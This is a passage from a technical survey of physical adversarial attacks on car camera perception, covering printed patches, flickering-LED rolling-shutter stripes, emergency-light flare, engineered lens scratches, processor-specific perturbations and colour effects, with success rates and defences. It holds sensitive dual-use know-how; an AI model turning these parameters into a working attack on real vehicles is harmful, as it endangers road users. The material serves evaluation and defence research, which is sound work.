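The resulting patches outperformed earlier designs in digital tests and in a physical test with screens and life-size cardboard figures. The screens made it easy to show every patch at the same position and angle. However, a screen emits its own light and needs no printer, so the test leaves out two of the losses that would affect a printed board. Bagley and colleagues also note that allowing more superpixels makes the attack stronger but less robust.

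Attackers can also simulate blur and scaling when optimising the patch. The resulting patch lacks details that would help close to the camera but vanish further away, so it is weaker up close or needs bolder colours.

A third option is to combine patterns for several distances, since an attacker can't replace a printed patch as the car approaches. For example, a fine pattern 12 centimetres wide could sit in the middle of a coarse half-metre patch. At 5 metres the fine pattern spans 34 pixels and can work by itself. At 40 metres it spans 4 pixels and blurs into nearly one colour, which has to suit the coarse pattern around it. The whole patch must still be large enough for the longest distance, and each pattern leaves less room for the other.

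A patch's effectiveness has to be measured at each distance. *AdvScene* points out that making a patch smoother and easier to print does not determine how well it performs once it is in place. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) runs 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle. Its printed patches were consistently effective from the front and less so from 30 degrees to the side. With so few trials, small differences between distances could be due to chance.

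A patch on clothing also bends as its wearer walks. *MotionPatch* (2026) optimises the pattern over simulated body movements, creases and lighting. In a physical test, the detector YOLOv5s found the walking pedestrian in 7.5% of frames by day and 25.4% in near darkness. With T-SEA, the next most effective patch in near darkness, it found the pedestrian in 55.7%. Detectors miss some people in the dark even without a patch, so the comparison between patches is more informative than the absolute detection rate. It suggests that optimising for body movement and lighting together can help.

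### A motion-blur test with small replicas

Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, tested whether a printed patch on a car's roof still hides the car from an overhead camera when there is motion blur. They used three palm-sized replicas with pull-back motors because driving real cars fast in a small area would have been dangerous. Their patch was already smooth because they had penalised total variation to keep low resolution from blurring it out.

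They compared three versions of the YOLOv3 detector: one without a defence, one fine-tuned on images from the camera's location, and one trained with their defence, ARMOR. The table shows the average confidence each version assigned to the cars. The usual threshold for a detection is 0.50.

| | No defence | Fine-tuned | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cars, no patch | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Real cars, printed patch | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
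| Moving replicas, no patch | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Moving replicas, printed patch | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

The patch still worked on the moving replicas, reducing the undefended detector's confidence from 0.92 to 0.11 and the fine-tuned detector's from 0.95 to 0.23. Blur did not weaken the attack enough to count as a defence. Wang and colleagues don't give the length of the blur in pixels, so how much blur a patch can withstand remains an open question.

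ARMOR resisted the patch far better, but without a patch, its confidence fell from 0.92 on real cars to 0.65 on moving replicas. The other two versions showed no such drop. ARMOR's training blacks out the background of many images and places random patches on the cars, which forces the detector to rely on the cars themselves. Wang and colleagues suspect that blur hurts ARMOR because it changes how the features it relies on look. The test changed the cars as well as adding blur, so the replicas may account for part of the difference. The results also varied widely between cars. An evaluator who considers robust training should therefore test it on blurred images without any attack, and include blur in the training if necessary.

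### Rolling-shutter stripes

The camera can degrade a pattern in the scene, but an attacker can also use the camera to create one. A rolling shutter exposes the rows of an image one after another, so a lamp that flickers during the exposure lights some rows more than others. If the flicker is fast enough, people see steady light, but the image has stripes.

Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, describe the image as

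$$I = I_{amb} + I_{sig}\,g(y), \qquad g(y)=\frac{1}{t_e}\int_{0}^{t_e} f(t_y+u)\,du$$

where $I_{amb}$ is the image in ambient light alone, $I_{sig}$ the image under the attacker's lamp alone at full strength, and $f$ the lamp's brightness over time, from 0 to 1. Row $y$ starts its exposure at $t_y$, and $u$ is the time since then, so $g(y)$ is the average brightness of the lamp while that row collects light.

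A lamp that flickers at 500 hertz completes a cycle in 2 milliseconds. If each row starts exposing 20 microseconds after the previous one, the stripes repeat every 2,000/20 = 100 rows. The exposure time determines how strong the stripes are. A long exposure covers whole cycles in every row, so the stripes average out. The table below gives the numbers for a lamp whose brightness rises and falls as a sine wave. The last column gives the motion blur of an object that moves sideways at 10 metres per second, 20 metres from the 1,400-pixel camera.

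| Exposure | Length in rows | Stripe contrast left | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2000 s | 25 | 90% | 0.35 pixels |
| 1/750 s | 67 | 41% | 0.9 pixels |
| 1/500 s | 100 | 0% | 1.4 pixels |
| 1/250 s | 200 | 0% | 2.8 pixels |

Short exposures reduce motion blur but strengthen the stripes. A slower flicker stays visible at longer exposures, but its stripes are wider. On this camera, a sign 0.75 metres tall covers only 52 rows at 20 metres, about half a flicker cycle at 500 hertz. To fit several stripes onto the sign, the attacker needs a faster flicker, which requires a shorter exposure.

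Sayles and colleagues tested the attack on a coffee mug, using a Samsung phone and the ResNet-101 image classifier. The classifier gave the attacker's chosen label in about 94% of photographs at exposures of 1/750 second or shorter. The attack stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250 second. In a separate test from varying viewpoints, it succeeded in 84% of images at 1/2000 second and 72% at 1/750 second.

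The stripes limit which wrong labels an attacker can produce, because each has a single translucent colour and runs across the whole lit object. In simulation, the classifier labelled the mug "perfume" in 99% of cases, but labelled a rifle "binoculars" in only 35%. The attacker's light also competes with ambient light. Optimising one signal for widely varying ambient light failed, so Sayles and colleagues prepared separate signals for different light levels. They expected the attack to be most useful indoors or in low light.

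#### GhostStripe on the road

Four years later, Guo and colleagues carried out the attack outdoors with GhostStripe, a system that lights a traffic sign with flickering LEDs. As the car moves, the sign changes size and position in the camera image. The stripes also drift from frame to frame unless the light pattern repeats at the camera's frame rate. GhostStripe tracks the car and adjusts the flicker timing to keep the sign's stripes roughly the same.

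The basic version of the attack cannot control which wrong sign the classifier outputs. A second version can, but it requires someone to attach a device to the victim's car that detects when each camera frame begins. Both versions require knowledge of the camera and at least the ability to submit images to the classifier.

In daytime tests at about 10 kilometres per hour, the basic version made the classifier misread a stop sign in an average of 81.5% of frames with white-box access and 73.4% with black-box access. The second version produced the attacker's chosen wrong label in 83.2% and 82.4% of frames, respectively. Randomly coloured stripes had almost no effect, so extra light alone does not explain the result. An earlier method without the timing control caused errors in 54.5% of frames, but the wrong label kept changing.

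The targeted attack was weaker at a distance, partly because a distant sign covers fewer image rows, so neighbouring parts of it receive nearly the same light. The attacker's chosen label appeared in 46.7% of frames when the camera first saw the whole sign, at up to 32 metres, but the rate stayed above 80% within 25 metres. The LEDs also affect the image less in strong ambient light, and Guo and colleagues suggest that an attacker would need to avoid direct sun on the sign.

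Some signs were harder to attack than others. With black-box access, the basic version never made the classifier misread a "yield" sign filmed by a stationary camera, probably because of the sign's distinctive shape. The classifier was a small network of an older type. The results show that a car camera can record usable stripes outdoors, but they don't give a success rate for current driving systems.

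In a one-tenth-scale indoor model, the targeted attack worked at every distance tested with exposures of 1/750 second or shorter. At 1/500 second it worked only up to the equivalent of 17.5 metres, and at 1/250 second it failed at every distance, although the stripes still caused other misreadings at short range. Lengthening the exposure is therefore an incomplete defence, and car cameras usually need exposures below 1/500 second to avoid motion blur.

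A global shutter exposes all rows at the same time, so the flicker can still brighten or darken the whole image but cannot produce stripes. Exposing the rows in random order would scatter the stripes across the image. Both defences require different sensors and add cost. A second camera with different timing or a different lens may also help, provided the car doesn't prioritise the attacked camera.

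### Flare from emergency lights

Bright light can scatter inside a lens and spread beyond the light source in the image. This flare can hide the object behind it without any designed pattern. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) used the front camera of a Tesla Model 3 to film a car with flashing emergency lights. The object detector SSD's confidence in recognising the car was 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 in one frame with them on.

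The effect occurred with all four detectors tested and in recordings from seven driver-assistance cameras. Confidence rose and fell about 1.3 times per second, the same rate a light sensor measured for the lamps. Three object-tracking programs did not make up for the missed detections. The effect also depended on the lamps used. With a red and blue set, the confidence of the detector Faster R-CNN was below 0.4 in 20% of frames, while a blue set had little effect on it.

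With the lights on, Faster R-CNN's lowest confidence fell from 0.95 in bright daylight to 0.59 in the dark. Its average confidence was highest at 10 metres. Closer to the car, the lights saturated much of the image. Further away, the car appeared smaller and the flare covered more of it.

Feldman and colleagues also varied the camera settings in the dark. The confidence became less stable as they lengthened the exposure from 1/500 to 1/30 second, but more stable as they raised the sensor gain. Both changes brighten the image, so brightness alone can't explain the result. A shorter exposure with more gain may reduce the effect of flare, but it also favors rolling-shutter stripes.

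Four existing flare-removal methods lowered Faster R-CNN's average confidence on real night videos of emergency vehicles from 0.63 to between 0.44 and 0.59. Feldman and colleagues' defence, Caracetamol, combines a flare remover with a detector retrained on images with artificial emergency lights. It also keeps the original detector's results so that it doesn't lose objects that detector found. Caracetamol raised average confidence from 0.63 to 0.81 for Faster R-CNN and from 0.50 to 0.71 for YOLOv3, but only from 0.49 to 0.56 for SSD. The flare remover added about 5 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics card.

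The study began with 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. It does not establish that flare from the vehicles' lights caused them, because Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's detectors or the crash footage. Investigators had named driver distraction as a primary cause. The lights are an ordinary hazard in those cases, and they become an attack only when someone uses them to disturb a car's detector.

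### Scratched lenses

A scratch on a camera's lens or protective cover can turn flare into an attack on that particular camera. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studied scratches that change how far away a vehicle appears to models that estimate distance from a single image. Such models depend on outlines, shading and the position of objects on the ground, and a bright streak near a vehicle can disturb all of these.

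The scratch is much too close to the camera to appear as a sharp line. By the defocus formula above, a point 2 centimetres from the lens blurs over about 147 pixels. When a headlight or a bright reflection shines through the scratch, the scattered light forms a long streak. The position and angle of the scratch determine where the streak can appear. Without a suitable light source, there is no streak and the image looks normal.

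He and colleagues optimised two scratches in simulation for sequences of up to 20 driving images, without changing them between images. At night, the strongest attacks shifted a vehicle's estimated distance by 32% of the true distance towards the camera or 36% away from it. Random scratches caused average shifts of at most 8%. Models that detect vehicles in three dimensions were less sensitive, with shifts of up to 8.5%.

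The optimised effect was less reliable in new scenes with different vehicles. Even at similar distances and angles, it retained between 24% and 92% of its strength, depending on the model, the time of day and the direction of the shift.

The physical test used two cameras to film an approaching car, one behind a plastic or glass cover engraved with scratches and one behind a clean cover. The effect was strongest when the car was between 15 and 30 metres away. In the strongest case, by day, the estimated distance changed from about 20 to 26 metres. The test compared estimates with those from the clean camera, not with a measured distance, and at night even two clean cameras differed by 3% to 6%. In a control with the car's headlights off, the scratched cover changed the average estimate by less than 2%, which supports the explanation.

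Very bright light can cause a different failure. When the headlights pointed straight at the camera, the detector missed the car in every frame with the scratched cover and in 6.1% of frames with the clean one. With high beams, it missed the car in every frame with either cover. Counting every missed car as a success for the scratch would therefore include failures that glare alone can cause.

A second lens did not prevent the attack. With one lens scratched, a commercial stereo camera measured a surface 21 metres away as about 2 metres away. Flare removal reduced the distance errors but risked removing real parts of the scene, and general image enhancement sometimes made the errors larger. Adversarial training failed once He and colleagues optimised new scratches against the retrained model. They recommend checking the optics directly, because cleaning up the image or retraining the model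 leaves the scratch in place.

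## In-camera image processing and compression

A pattern that is clear in the RAW image can change a good deal before it reaches the detector. The order and details of the processing differ between products. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (Phan, Mannan and Heide, 2021) describes two hardware image signal processors (ISPs). Intel's Movidius Myriad 2 filters noise before and after demosaicing and also sharpens the image. ARM's Mali-C71 merges several exposures and reduces noise before it demosaics.

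### What each stage does to a pattern

Demosaicing can cause large colour errors in fine detail. If a black and white checkerboard has squares exactly one pixel wide in the image, all the red and blue elements of a Bayer sensor can fall on white squares and all the green ones on black squares. The ISP then receives full red and blue but no green, and outputs solid magenta. If the checkerboard moves by one pixel, the output is solid green. Lens blur makes real cases milder, but fine black and white detail can still reach the detector as a false colour.

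White balance multiplies the red, green and blue readings by separate factors so that white objects look white. This can push strong colours past the upper limit and erase differences between them. If the factor for red is 2, two inks with red readings of 0.55 and 0.75 (on a scale from 0 to 1) both end up at 1. Automatic white balance calculates its factors from the scene, so the same print may come out a different colour in front of a lawn than in front of a brick wall.

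Denoising removes faint patterns far more than bold ones. A bilateral filter, for example, averages each pixel with its neighbours but gives less weight to neighbours of a different colour. With the settings Phan and colleagues used, a neighbour whose colour differs by 0.05 keeps 94% of its weight, so the filter largely evens out the difference. A neighbour that differs by 0.5 keeps only 0.1%, so the edge stays sharp.

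Tone correction can strengthen a pattern. A typical gamma curve raises each value to the power 1/2.2. Around a brightness of 0.05, the curve makes small differences about 2.3 times larger, while around 0.8 it halves them. The same faint detail may therefore stand out more in dark parts of the image than in bright ones. Sharpening also adds contrast along edges.

Resizing often averages neighbouring pixels, which removes fine detail. Some fast methods skip pixels instead, so shrinking an image to a third of its width and height uses only one pixel in nine. An attacker who controls exactly those pixels can hide a picture that appears only after resizing, but placing a printed object that precisely is hard. Of the three scaling attacks that Kühr and colleagues rate, two start from an image file, and the third has a range of less than a metre.

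JPEG compression divides the image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks, separates each block into coarse and fine variations, and rounds the strength of each variation. If the rounding step for a fine variation is 40, a strength of 15 becomes 0 and a strength of 90 becomes 80, so faint detail disappears while bold detail survives with a small error. JPEG also commonly stores colour at half the resolution of brightness, which leaves only about eight colour samples across the pedestrian's board when it is 16 pixels wide at 30 metres.

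### Attacks tuned to one processor

Hardware image signal processors (ISPs) are proprietary, so an attacker can't compute a gradient through them. According to Phan and colleagues, estimating the gradient by trial and error would take a few thousand captures per image, and each capture took them at least 3 seconds. At that rate, 3,000 captures would take at least two and a half hours.

They instead trained a neural network to imitate each ISP, using 4,200 images. The network's output looked right, but its gradients were often misleading. So they perturbed the images they wanted to attack, ran them through the real ISP and trained the network further on the results. This raised the attack's success rate by more than 12 percentage points at every perturbation size tested.

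With these networks they could look for a perturbation $\delta$ that fools one camera and spares the others:

$$\min_{\delta}\; L(f(x+\delta),\,t) + \sum_i L(f_i(x+\delta),\,f_i(x))$$

Here $x$ is the RAW image, $f$ is the targeted ISP followed by the classifier, and $t$ is the wrong label the attacker wants. Each $f_i$ is another ISP followed by the same classifier. The first term rewards the wrong label for the targeted ISP, and the sum penalises any change in the classifier's output for the other ISPs.

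Phan and colleagues tested the two hardware ISPs and two simple software ones. The table shows how often the attack produced the chosen label on the ISP it was designed for, and how often the same RAW image caused any misclassification on a different ISP.

| Perturbation optimised for | Own ISP | Other ISPs | Own ISP, sparing others | Other ISPs, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movidius Myriad 2 | 93.5% | 28.4–39.7% | 92.2% | 4.3% |
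| ARM Mali-C71 | 94.4% | 14.5–34.3% | 93.8% | 4.8% |
| Demosaicing and smoothing | 97.3% | 18.9–94.3% | 97.3% | 4.7% |
| Demosaicing only | 98.2% | 23.3–40.4% | 98.2% | 4.8% |

Even when the attacker doesn't try to spare other cameras, a perturbation optimised for one ISP usually fails on another. The exception was perturbations optimised with smoothing and tested without it, which succeeded 94.3% of the time, apparently because a pattern that can withstand smoothing doesn't depend on it. Perturbations optimised without smoothing succeeded only 40.4% of the time when tested with it.

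The paper's headline 92% fooling rate is the Movidius result. On a stricter measure, which also requires nearly unchanged results from the other three ISPs, the rates were between 87.6% and 92.1%.

Only the ISPs were physical in what Phan and colleagues call a "physical ISP attack". They photographed ordinary images on a monitor and then added the perturbation to the RAW data by computer, changing each value by at most about 3% of the range, so the perturbation never passed through a lens or a sensor. An attacker would need access to the data between the sensor and the ISP, so these figures don't apply to a printed board.

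### Attacks tuned to one lens

In a second experiment, Phan and colleagues displayed the perturbed images on the monitor, so the perturbation passed through the whole camera. They used the ARM ISP throughout and switched between a commercial glass lens and a plastic lens made to their own design. Attacks tuned to one lens fooled the camera about 90% of the time with that lens and less than 10% of the time with the other. Without the term that discourages attacks from also working with the other lens, success rose to about 96%, and 34% to 41% of the attacks transferred.

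Optimising without accounting for the camera, as most attackers did at the time, cut success with the plastic lens from as much as 95% to 0.1%. This comparison covers the screen, lens, sensor and ISP together, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from processing. The perturbation that accounted for the camera was also more visible.

The monitor stood directly in front of a camera on a tripod, at a fixed distance and angle, and every image had its own perturbation across the whole picture. The two lenses also differed much more than two copies of the same product would. For an evaluator, a failed attack on one camera is weak evidence about another, even if both use the same model. An update that changes the processing might also invalidate an earlier test.

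### A patch for unseen cameras

The comparison of AdvPatch on six cameras, described at the start, comes from a study by Wei and colleagues. They wanted one printed patch that would hide a person from YOLOv5 on any camera, and they call it CAP, for camera-agnostic patch.

Their ISP model is also a neural network. They trained it on 2,270 pairs of images from an open-source ISP simulator, and it takes six settings as additional inputs. These settings control colour and tone correction and denoising. The optimisation then alternates between two opponents:

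1. The attacker keeps the six settings fixed and improves the patch for 20 steps.
2. The defender keeps the patch fixed and adjusts the settings for 20 steps to make the patch as weak as possible.

This is a form of worst-case optimisation, with the ISP settings as the conditions. The six real cameras played no part in it.

The software sends only the patch through the network, at 300 by 300 pixels, and pastes the result into a finished photograph. It can therefore imitate changes in colour, tone and smoothness, but not the effect of demosaicing on a distant patch that spans only a few pixels. The model also leaves out exposure time, aperture and sensor sensitivity.

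For the physical test, Wei and colleagues took 20 pictures of each patch with each camera. The table gives the attack success rates in percent, including rates for two reduced versions of CAP, one without the ISP model and one that keeps the model but draws its settings at random instead of using a defender.

| | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
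| Random noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AdvPatch | 20 | 35 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 17.5 |
| T-SEA | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| CAP without ISP model | 55 | 70 | 60 | 75 | 85 | 75 | 70.0 |
| CAP with random settings | 75 | 65 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 50 | 68.3 |
| CAP in full | 95 | 95 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 95 | 95.8 |

The full version of CAP worked on every camera, a strong result for devices the attacker had not modelled. But CAP already reached 70% without any ISP model, so most of its lead over AdvPatch must come from something else in the training, perhaps the way the patch was optimised against this particular detector.

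Adding the ISP model with random settings made no measurable difference. The attack succeeded in 82 of 120 pictures with the model and 84 without it, and the results varied just as much between cameras. Wei and colleagues describe the version with the model as slightly better, based on example pictures, but the counts don't support that. Random settings amount to ordinary EOT over the camera's processing, so EOT was not enough in this test, and the gain of about 26 percentage points came only with the defender.

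However, that comparison rests on one printed patch per version, and another optimisation run could have produced a better or worse patch by chance. The sample also includes no car cameras. How far to trust 20 pictures per camera is a question for the testing stage.

Two projector attacks on face recognition address the same problem. *ProjAttacker* (Liu, Wei et al., 2025) adds simulated image processing to the optimisation to help the projected pattern work under varied imaging conditions. *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector-camera System* (Jiang, Liu et al., 2025) instead adapts the pattern to the device in use, which suits an attacker who knows the camera.

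### Whether processing weakens attacks

Wei and colleagues describe the ISP as a "natural defender" that inherently weakens attacks. Their own digital test points the other way. They applied four different ISP settings to test images with patches and measured the success rate in percent:

| | Unaltered | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 7.3 | 14.9 | 11.0 | 10.9 | 8.5 |
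| AdvPatch | 19.7 | 38.3 | 30.4 | 28.2 | 22.9 |
| T-SEA | 44.5 | 53.0 | 52.7 | 44.7 | 47.4 |
| CAP | 54.4 | 64.5 | 73.8 | 57.4 | 68.2 |

They tested nine patches, including the random noise, which gives 36 comparisons with the unaltered images. The success rate rose in 35 of them.

The rise also occurred with random noise, so part of it is unrelated to adversarial design. Altered processing probably makes people with any covering harder to detect. But the adversarial patches often gained more than noise did. AdvPatch's lead over noise grew from 12.4 percentage points to between 14.4 and 23.4. These settings therefore helped the attacker, at least on this detector.

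T-SEA fell from 44.5% in the digital test to 0.8% in the physical one. Wei and colleagues attribute this mostly to the surplus boxes that T-SEA produces, so the drop may not support the idea of a natural defender. In the physical test, they counted an attack as failed if the detector drew any box on the person, even one that covered only half the body.

In-camera processing can remove faint perturbations through denoising and rounding, but it may not weaken a bold printed patch. Phan and colleagues' summary, that an image signal processor (ISP) can destroy, introduce or amplify a pattern, fits the evidence better than a general claim that processing weakens adversarial examples.

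### Passing images through a learned RAW stage

In *All You Need is RAW*, Zhang, Dong and Heide (2022) used image processing as a deliberate defence. A neural network estimates the RAW image from the suspect colour image. Two ISPs, one another neural network and the other a conventional program, then process this estimate separately. The defence blends their outputs, giving the neural network's 70% of the weight and the conventional program's 30%. The networks learned from 20,000 pairs of RAW and colour images taken with a phone and a Canon camera, and needed no adversarial examples.

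The defence worked well against attackers who did not know about it. With it, the classifier ResNet-101 labelled 66% of images correctly under a standard iterative attack that changed pixel values by up to 4 of 255 levels. The next best defence reached 50%, and JPEG compression reached 22%. Training on artificial RAW images instead of real ones reduced accuracy from 66% to 47%. Converting images back only part of the way also weakened the defence.

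The conventional ISP was meant to stop attackers from computing a gradient through the defence. It contributed little else, since removing it lowered accuracy only from 66.0% to 65.4% in a test against a simpler attack. But attackers can get around a missing gradient by using an approximation, such as the straight-through estimator.

An attack of this kind, known as BPDA, cut accuracy with the RAW defence to 39% on ResNet-101 and 36% on Inception v3, so attackers who know of the defence can defeat it in most cases. The six competing defences did far worse, with accuracy falling to between 0% and 6%. Zhang, Dong and Heide had modified the RAW defence slightly for this test. Phan and colleagues' imitation networks could allow a stronger attack, since they provide usable gradients even for commercial chips.

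All of these attacks added faint perturbations to image files. The defence may be much less effective against a printed patch, because a photographed patch has already passed through a real sensor and looks like natural RAW data. Attackers can also fake the traces that a camera leaves. *ISPCloak* (2026) adds realistic sensor noise to AI-generated images and runs them through a simulated ISP, so that deepfake detectors classify them as photographs.

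### Compression as a defence

Compressing photographs again with JPEG before detection made some of Wei and colleagues' patches more effective. The success rate rose from 70.0% to 90.8% for CAP without an ISP model and from 68.3% to 89.2% for CAP with random settings, while that of the full version fell from 95.8% to 93.3%. After compression, the full version succeeded in only three to five more of the 120 pictures than the other two versions.

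Adversarial training did much better. Detectors retrained on the patches missed at most 10.8% of the people who carried one, and their average precision without an attack fell by no more than one point. In the digital results, however, the retrained detectors had a higher average precision on images with patches (92 to 96) than on ordinary images (84 to 85). They may have learned to treat the patch as a sign that a person is there, which wouldn't help against a new pattern.

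JPEG compression has offered little protection against attackers who account for it. In *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), such attackers cut ResNet-50's accuracy on JPEG-compressed images to 5.2% by changing pixels by up to 4 levels, and to 0.2% with changes of up to 8. Learned codecs, which compress images with neural networks, preserved accuracy better if they filled in realistic detail. With one codec whose realism is adjustable, accuracy was 16.3% at the low setting and 34.5% at the high setting. Even at the high setting, accuracy fell to 8.0% when attackers could change pixels by up to 16 levels. Most of these attacks ran for only 10 steps, so longer ones might reduce accuracy further.

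Older codecs can look better when attackers make no allowance for compression. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) compressed perturbed face images to between 512 and 1,024 bytes. JPEG 2000, a conventional codec, removed the most perturbation in nearly every test, and it removed more at smaller file sizes. The study's own learned codecs were among the least effective, and file size had little effect on how much they removed. The two studies used different tasks and codecs, but their results suggest that a ranking of codecs means little without a description of what the attacker knows.

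A learned codec is also a neural network, so attackers can target it directly. The survey *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026) reports that perturbations made on one learned codec may transfer to others the attacker has never used.

The effect of compression also depends on whether the perturbation is added before or after it. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, found that attacks were stronger when they perturbed images after compression. On a set of small images, a one-step attack reduced accuracy to 23.4% without compression and to 8.5% when the images were first compressed with JPEG. This result is relevant to attackers who can tamper with stored or transmitted images, but it doesn't apply to a printed board, because the camera always compresses the image after the board is printed.

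### Video compression and car processors

Video codecs such as H.264 and H.265 compress images much as JPEG does, but they also predict frames from other frames. How much of a patch's detail survives can therefore depend on movement and data rate as well as on the pattern. An attacker can't compute a gradient through a real codec. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) points out the same problem for watermarks, which must also survive processing. Tests with real video codecs are uncommon even in watermarking research, and robustness to one codec may not carry over to another.

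Some tests described as compression tests omit the rounding that H.264 and H.265 perform, which is the difficult part for a perturbation to survive. *Protecting Your Video Content* (2025) reports that digital perturbations against video-captioning models survived conversion to another file format, but the codec, FFV1, is lossless. The perturbations also remained effective after software halved the video's width and height and then enlarged it again, once the optimisation accounted for the resizing. This test didn't include the rounding either.

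There is also little evidence from car hardware. Kühr and colleagues reviewed 42 security papers, of which only five deal with the ISP stage. They criticise the use of smartphones and semi-professional cameras in place of automotive ones. The Mali-C71 experiments from 2021 used a hardware ISP meant for cars, but displayed the perturbation on a monitor or added it to the RAW data. Wei and colleagues tested printed patches, but with consumer cameras.

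An evaluator should also find out which image the detector receives. A car may compress video only for recording and give the detector uncompressed frames, in which case a test on recorded footage includes compression that the real system skips. Some detectors, such as the one *ILLRAW* (2026) proposes, take RAW images directly and have no conventional ISP. Success rates measured on processed images could overstate or understate how well an attack works against them.

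## Light sources, colour and infrared

The colour of a printed pattern in an image depends on the light that falls on it and on the camera, as well as on the ink. For each colour channel $k$, a sensor element produces the reading

$$r_k = \int E(\lambda)\,R(\lambda)\,S_k(\lambda)\,d\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength, $E$ the illumination, $R$ the share of it that the surface reflects, and $S_k$ the sensitivity of the channel, including its colour filter. The integral reduces a whole spectrum to one number, so two surfaces with different spectra can give the same reading. This is called metamerism.

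Suppose light had only two wavelength bands and a channel was equally sensitive to both. The brackets give the values for the first and second band.

| Surface | Under light (1, 1) | Under light (1.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ink A (0.6, 0.2) | 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 |
| Ink B (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 | 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 |
| White paper (1, 1) | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A pattern printed in ink A on a background of ink B is invisible under the first lamp and visible under the second. White balance can't correct this, because white paper gives the same reading under both lamps. Changing the camera can have the same effect as changing the lamp, because $E$ and $S_k$ are multiplied. A channel with sensitivities of 1.5 and 0.5 would give different readings for the two inks even under the first lamp. An attacker who matches colours under one lamp with one camera may therefore get a different pattern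 under another lamp or with another camera.

*Uncertainty Quantification in HSI Reconstruction using Physics-Aware Diffusion Priors and Optics-Encoded Measurements* (2025) splits a spectrum into the part that determines a camera's readings and a remainder that the camera cannot detect, called the metameric black. In the example, ink A is ink B plus (0.2, −0.2), which sums to zero under equal light. A colour camera has three channels, so a spectrum described by 31 numbers can change in 28 independent ways without changing the camera's readings.

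*One-to-Many Spectral Upsampling of Reflectances and Transmittances* (2023) used this freedom to create computer renderings of a pattern that is hidden under standard daylight but appears under a fluorescent lamp. In *Controlling the color appearance of objects by optimizing the illumination spectrum*, Yamaguchi, Tsuchida and colleagues (2024) designed a lighting system that makes two objects of different colours look the same. Neither paper attacked a vision model. A patch that works only under a chosen lamp is possible in principle, but it would need real inks with suitable spectra.

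Ordinary lamps already cause considerable colour errors. In *Off the Planckian Locus*, Tedla, Little and colleagues (2025) photographed a colour chart with two phones and two larger cameras under 790 light spectra, many of them mixtures of LEDs. They treated the recorded and true colours as vectors of three values and measured the error as the angle between them. With the standard correction, which interpolates between settings for daylight and incandescent light, the average error was 3.3 to 4.6 degrees and the 90th percentile was 7.9 to 10 degrees, depending on the camera.

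Even the best linear correction for each light, calculated from the chart's known colours, left more than half of the average error. The chart contained no adversarial patterns, so these figures can't be converted into attack success rates, but they do show that an attacker can't rely on the camera to undo the effect of the light.

### Printable colours

Printing changes a perturbation's colours even before lighting affects them. "Accessorize to a Crime", the 2016 paper on adversarial eyeglass frames, reports that printing and scanning a perturbation changed its pixels by 22.9 levels out of 255 on average. By comparison, the faint perturbations first computed for whole faces changed pixels by only 1.7 levels.

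They therefore added a penalty for colours that the printer can't produce, the non-printability score. For a pixel with colour $\hat p$ it is

$$\text{NPS}(\hat p)=\prod_{p\in P}|\hat p-p|$$

where $P$ is a set of printable colours. To find these, they printed a palette, photographed it and reduced the result to 30 representative colours. If a printer could produce only two greys, 0.2 and 0.8, a pixel at 0.5 would score 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and a pixel at 0.2 would score zero. The optimiser minimises the sum over all pixels together with the attack's loss, so it avoids unprintable colours unless they help the attack a lot.

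A colour with a score of zero can still print incorrectly, because a printer that can produce a certain red may print a different one when that red is requested. The same researchers corrected for this by measuring how each requested colour printed and recording the results in a colour map. They then requested the colour whose printed result was closest to the one they wanted.

The penalty and the map both depend on the camera and the lighting used to measure the palette. An attacker who photographed inks A and B only under the first lamp would treat them as the same colour, and the optimisation would not account for their difference under the second.

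*DOEPatch* (2023) uses the penalty for patches on T-shirts and reports a similarity of 0.82 to 0.83 between the hues before and after printing. This score compares only how much of each hue the patch contains, so it would stay the same if two areas of the patch swapped colours, though the attack might fail.

Brightness randomisation, which is part of most EOT lists, leaves the same gap. If two inks both read 0.8, multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.56 for both, and no common factor can give 1.0 for one and 0.8 for the other. Changing the red, green and blue channels separately imitates a tinted lamp somewhat better, but two inks with identical readings still remain identical. To prepare for different lamps, an attacker has to simulate the inks' spectra or photograph printed samples under each lamp.

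### A uniform colour shift and a real lamp

Some evidence suggests that colour hardly matters. In *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch*, Shao (2023) tested patches that make the classifier ResNet-50 output a chosen label. The patches measured 70 by 70 pixels on images 224 pixels wide, and some used only part of the brightness range to be less conspicuous. Shao added a constant to all colour values of a patch, blurred it slightly, or changed its values at random by up to a given percentage to imitate printing errors. The table shows how often the classifier gave 1,000 test images the attacker's label.

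| Brightness range used | Unchanged | Uniform shift | Blur | Random drift, 10% | Random drift, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 89.4% | 90.8% | 47.8% | 87.6% | 83.3% |
| 0.35 | 89.5% | 87.9% | 22.7% | 84.2% | 67.2% |
| 0.24 | 74.2% | 75.3% | 10.1% | 68.6% | 27.3% |

The uniform shift changed the success rate by less than two percentage points, while a blur over 3 by 3 pixels cut it by roughly half or more. Unlike blur, the shift preserves all differences between neighbouring points. Shao concludes that the patch depends on local texture and needs no specific colour.

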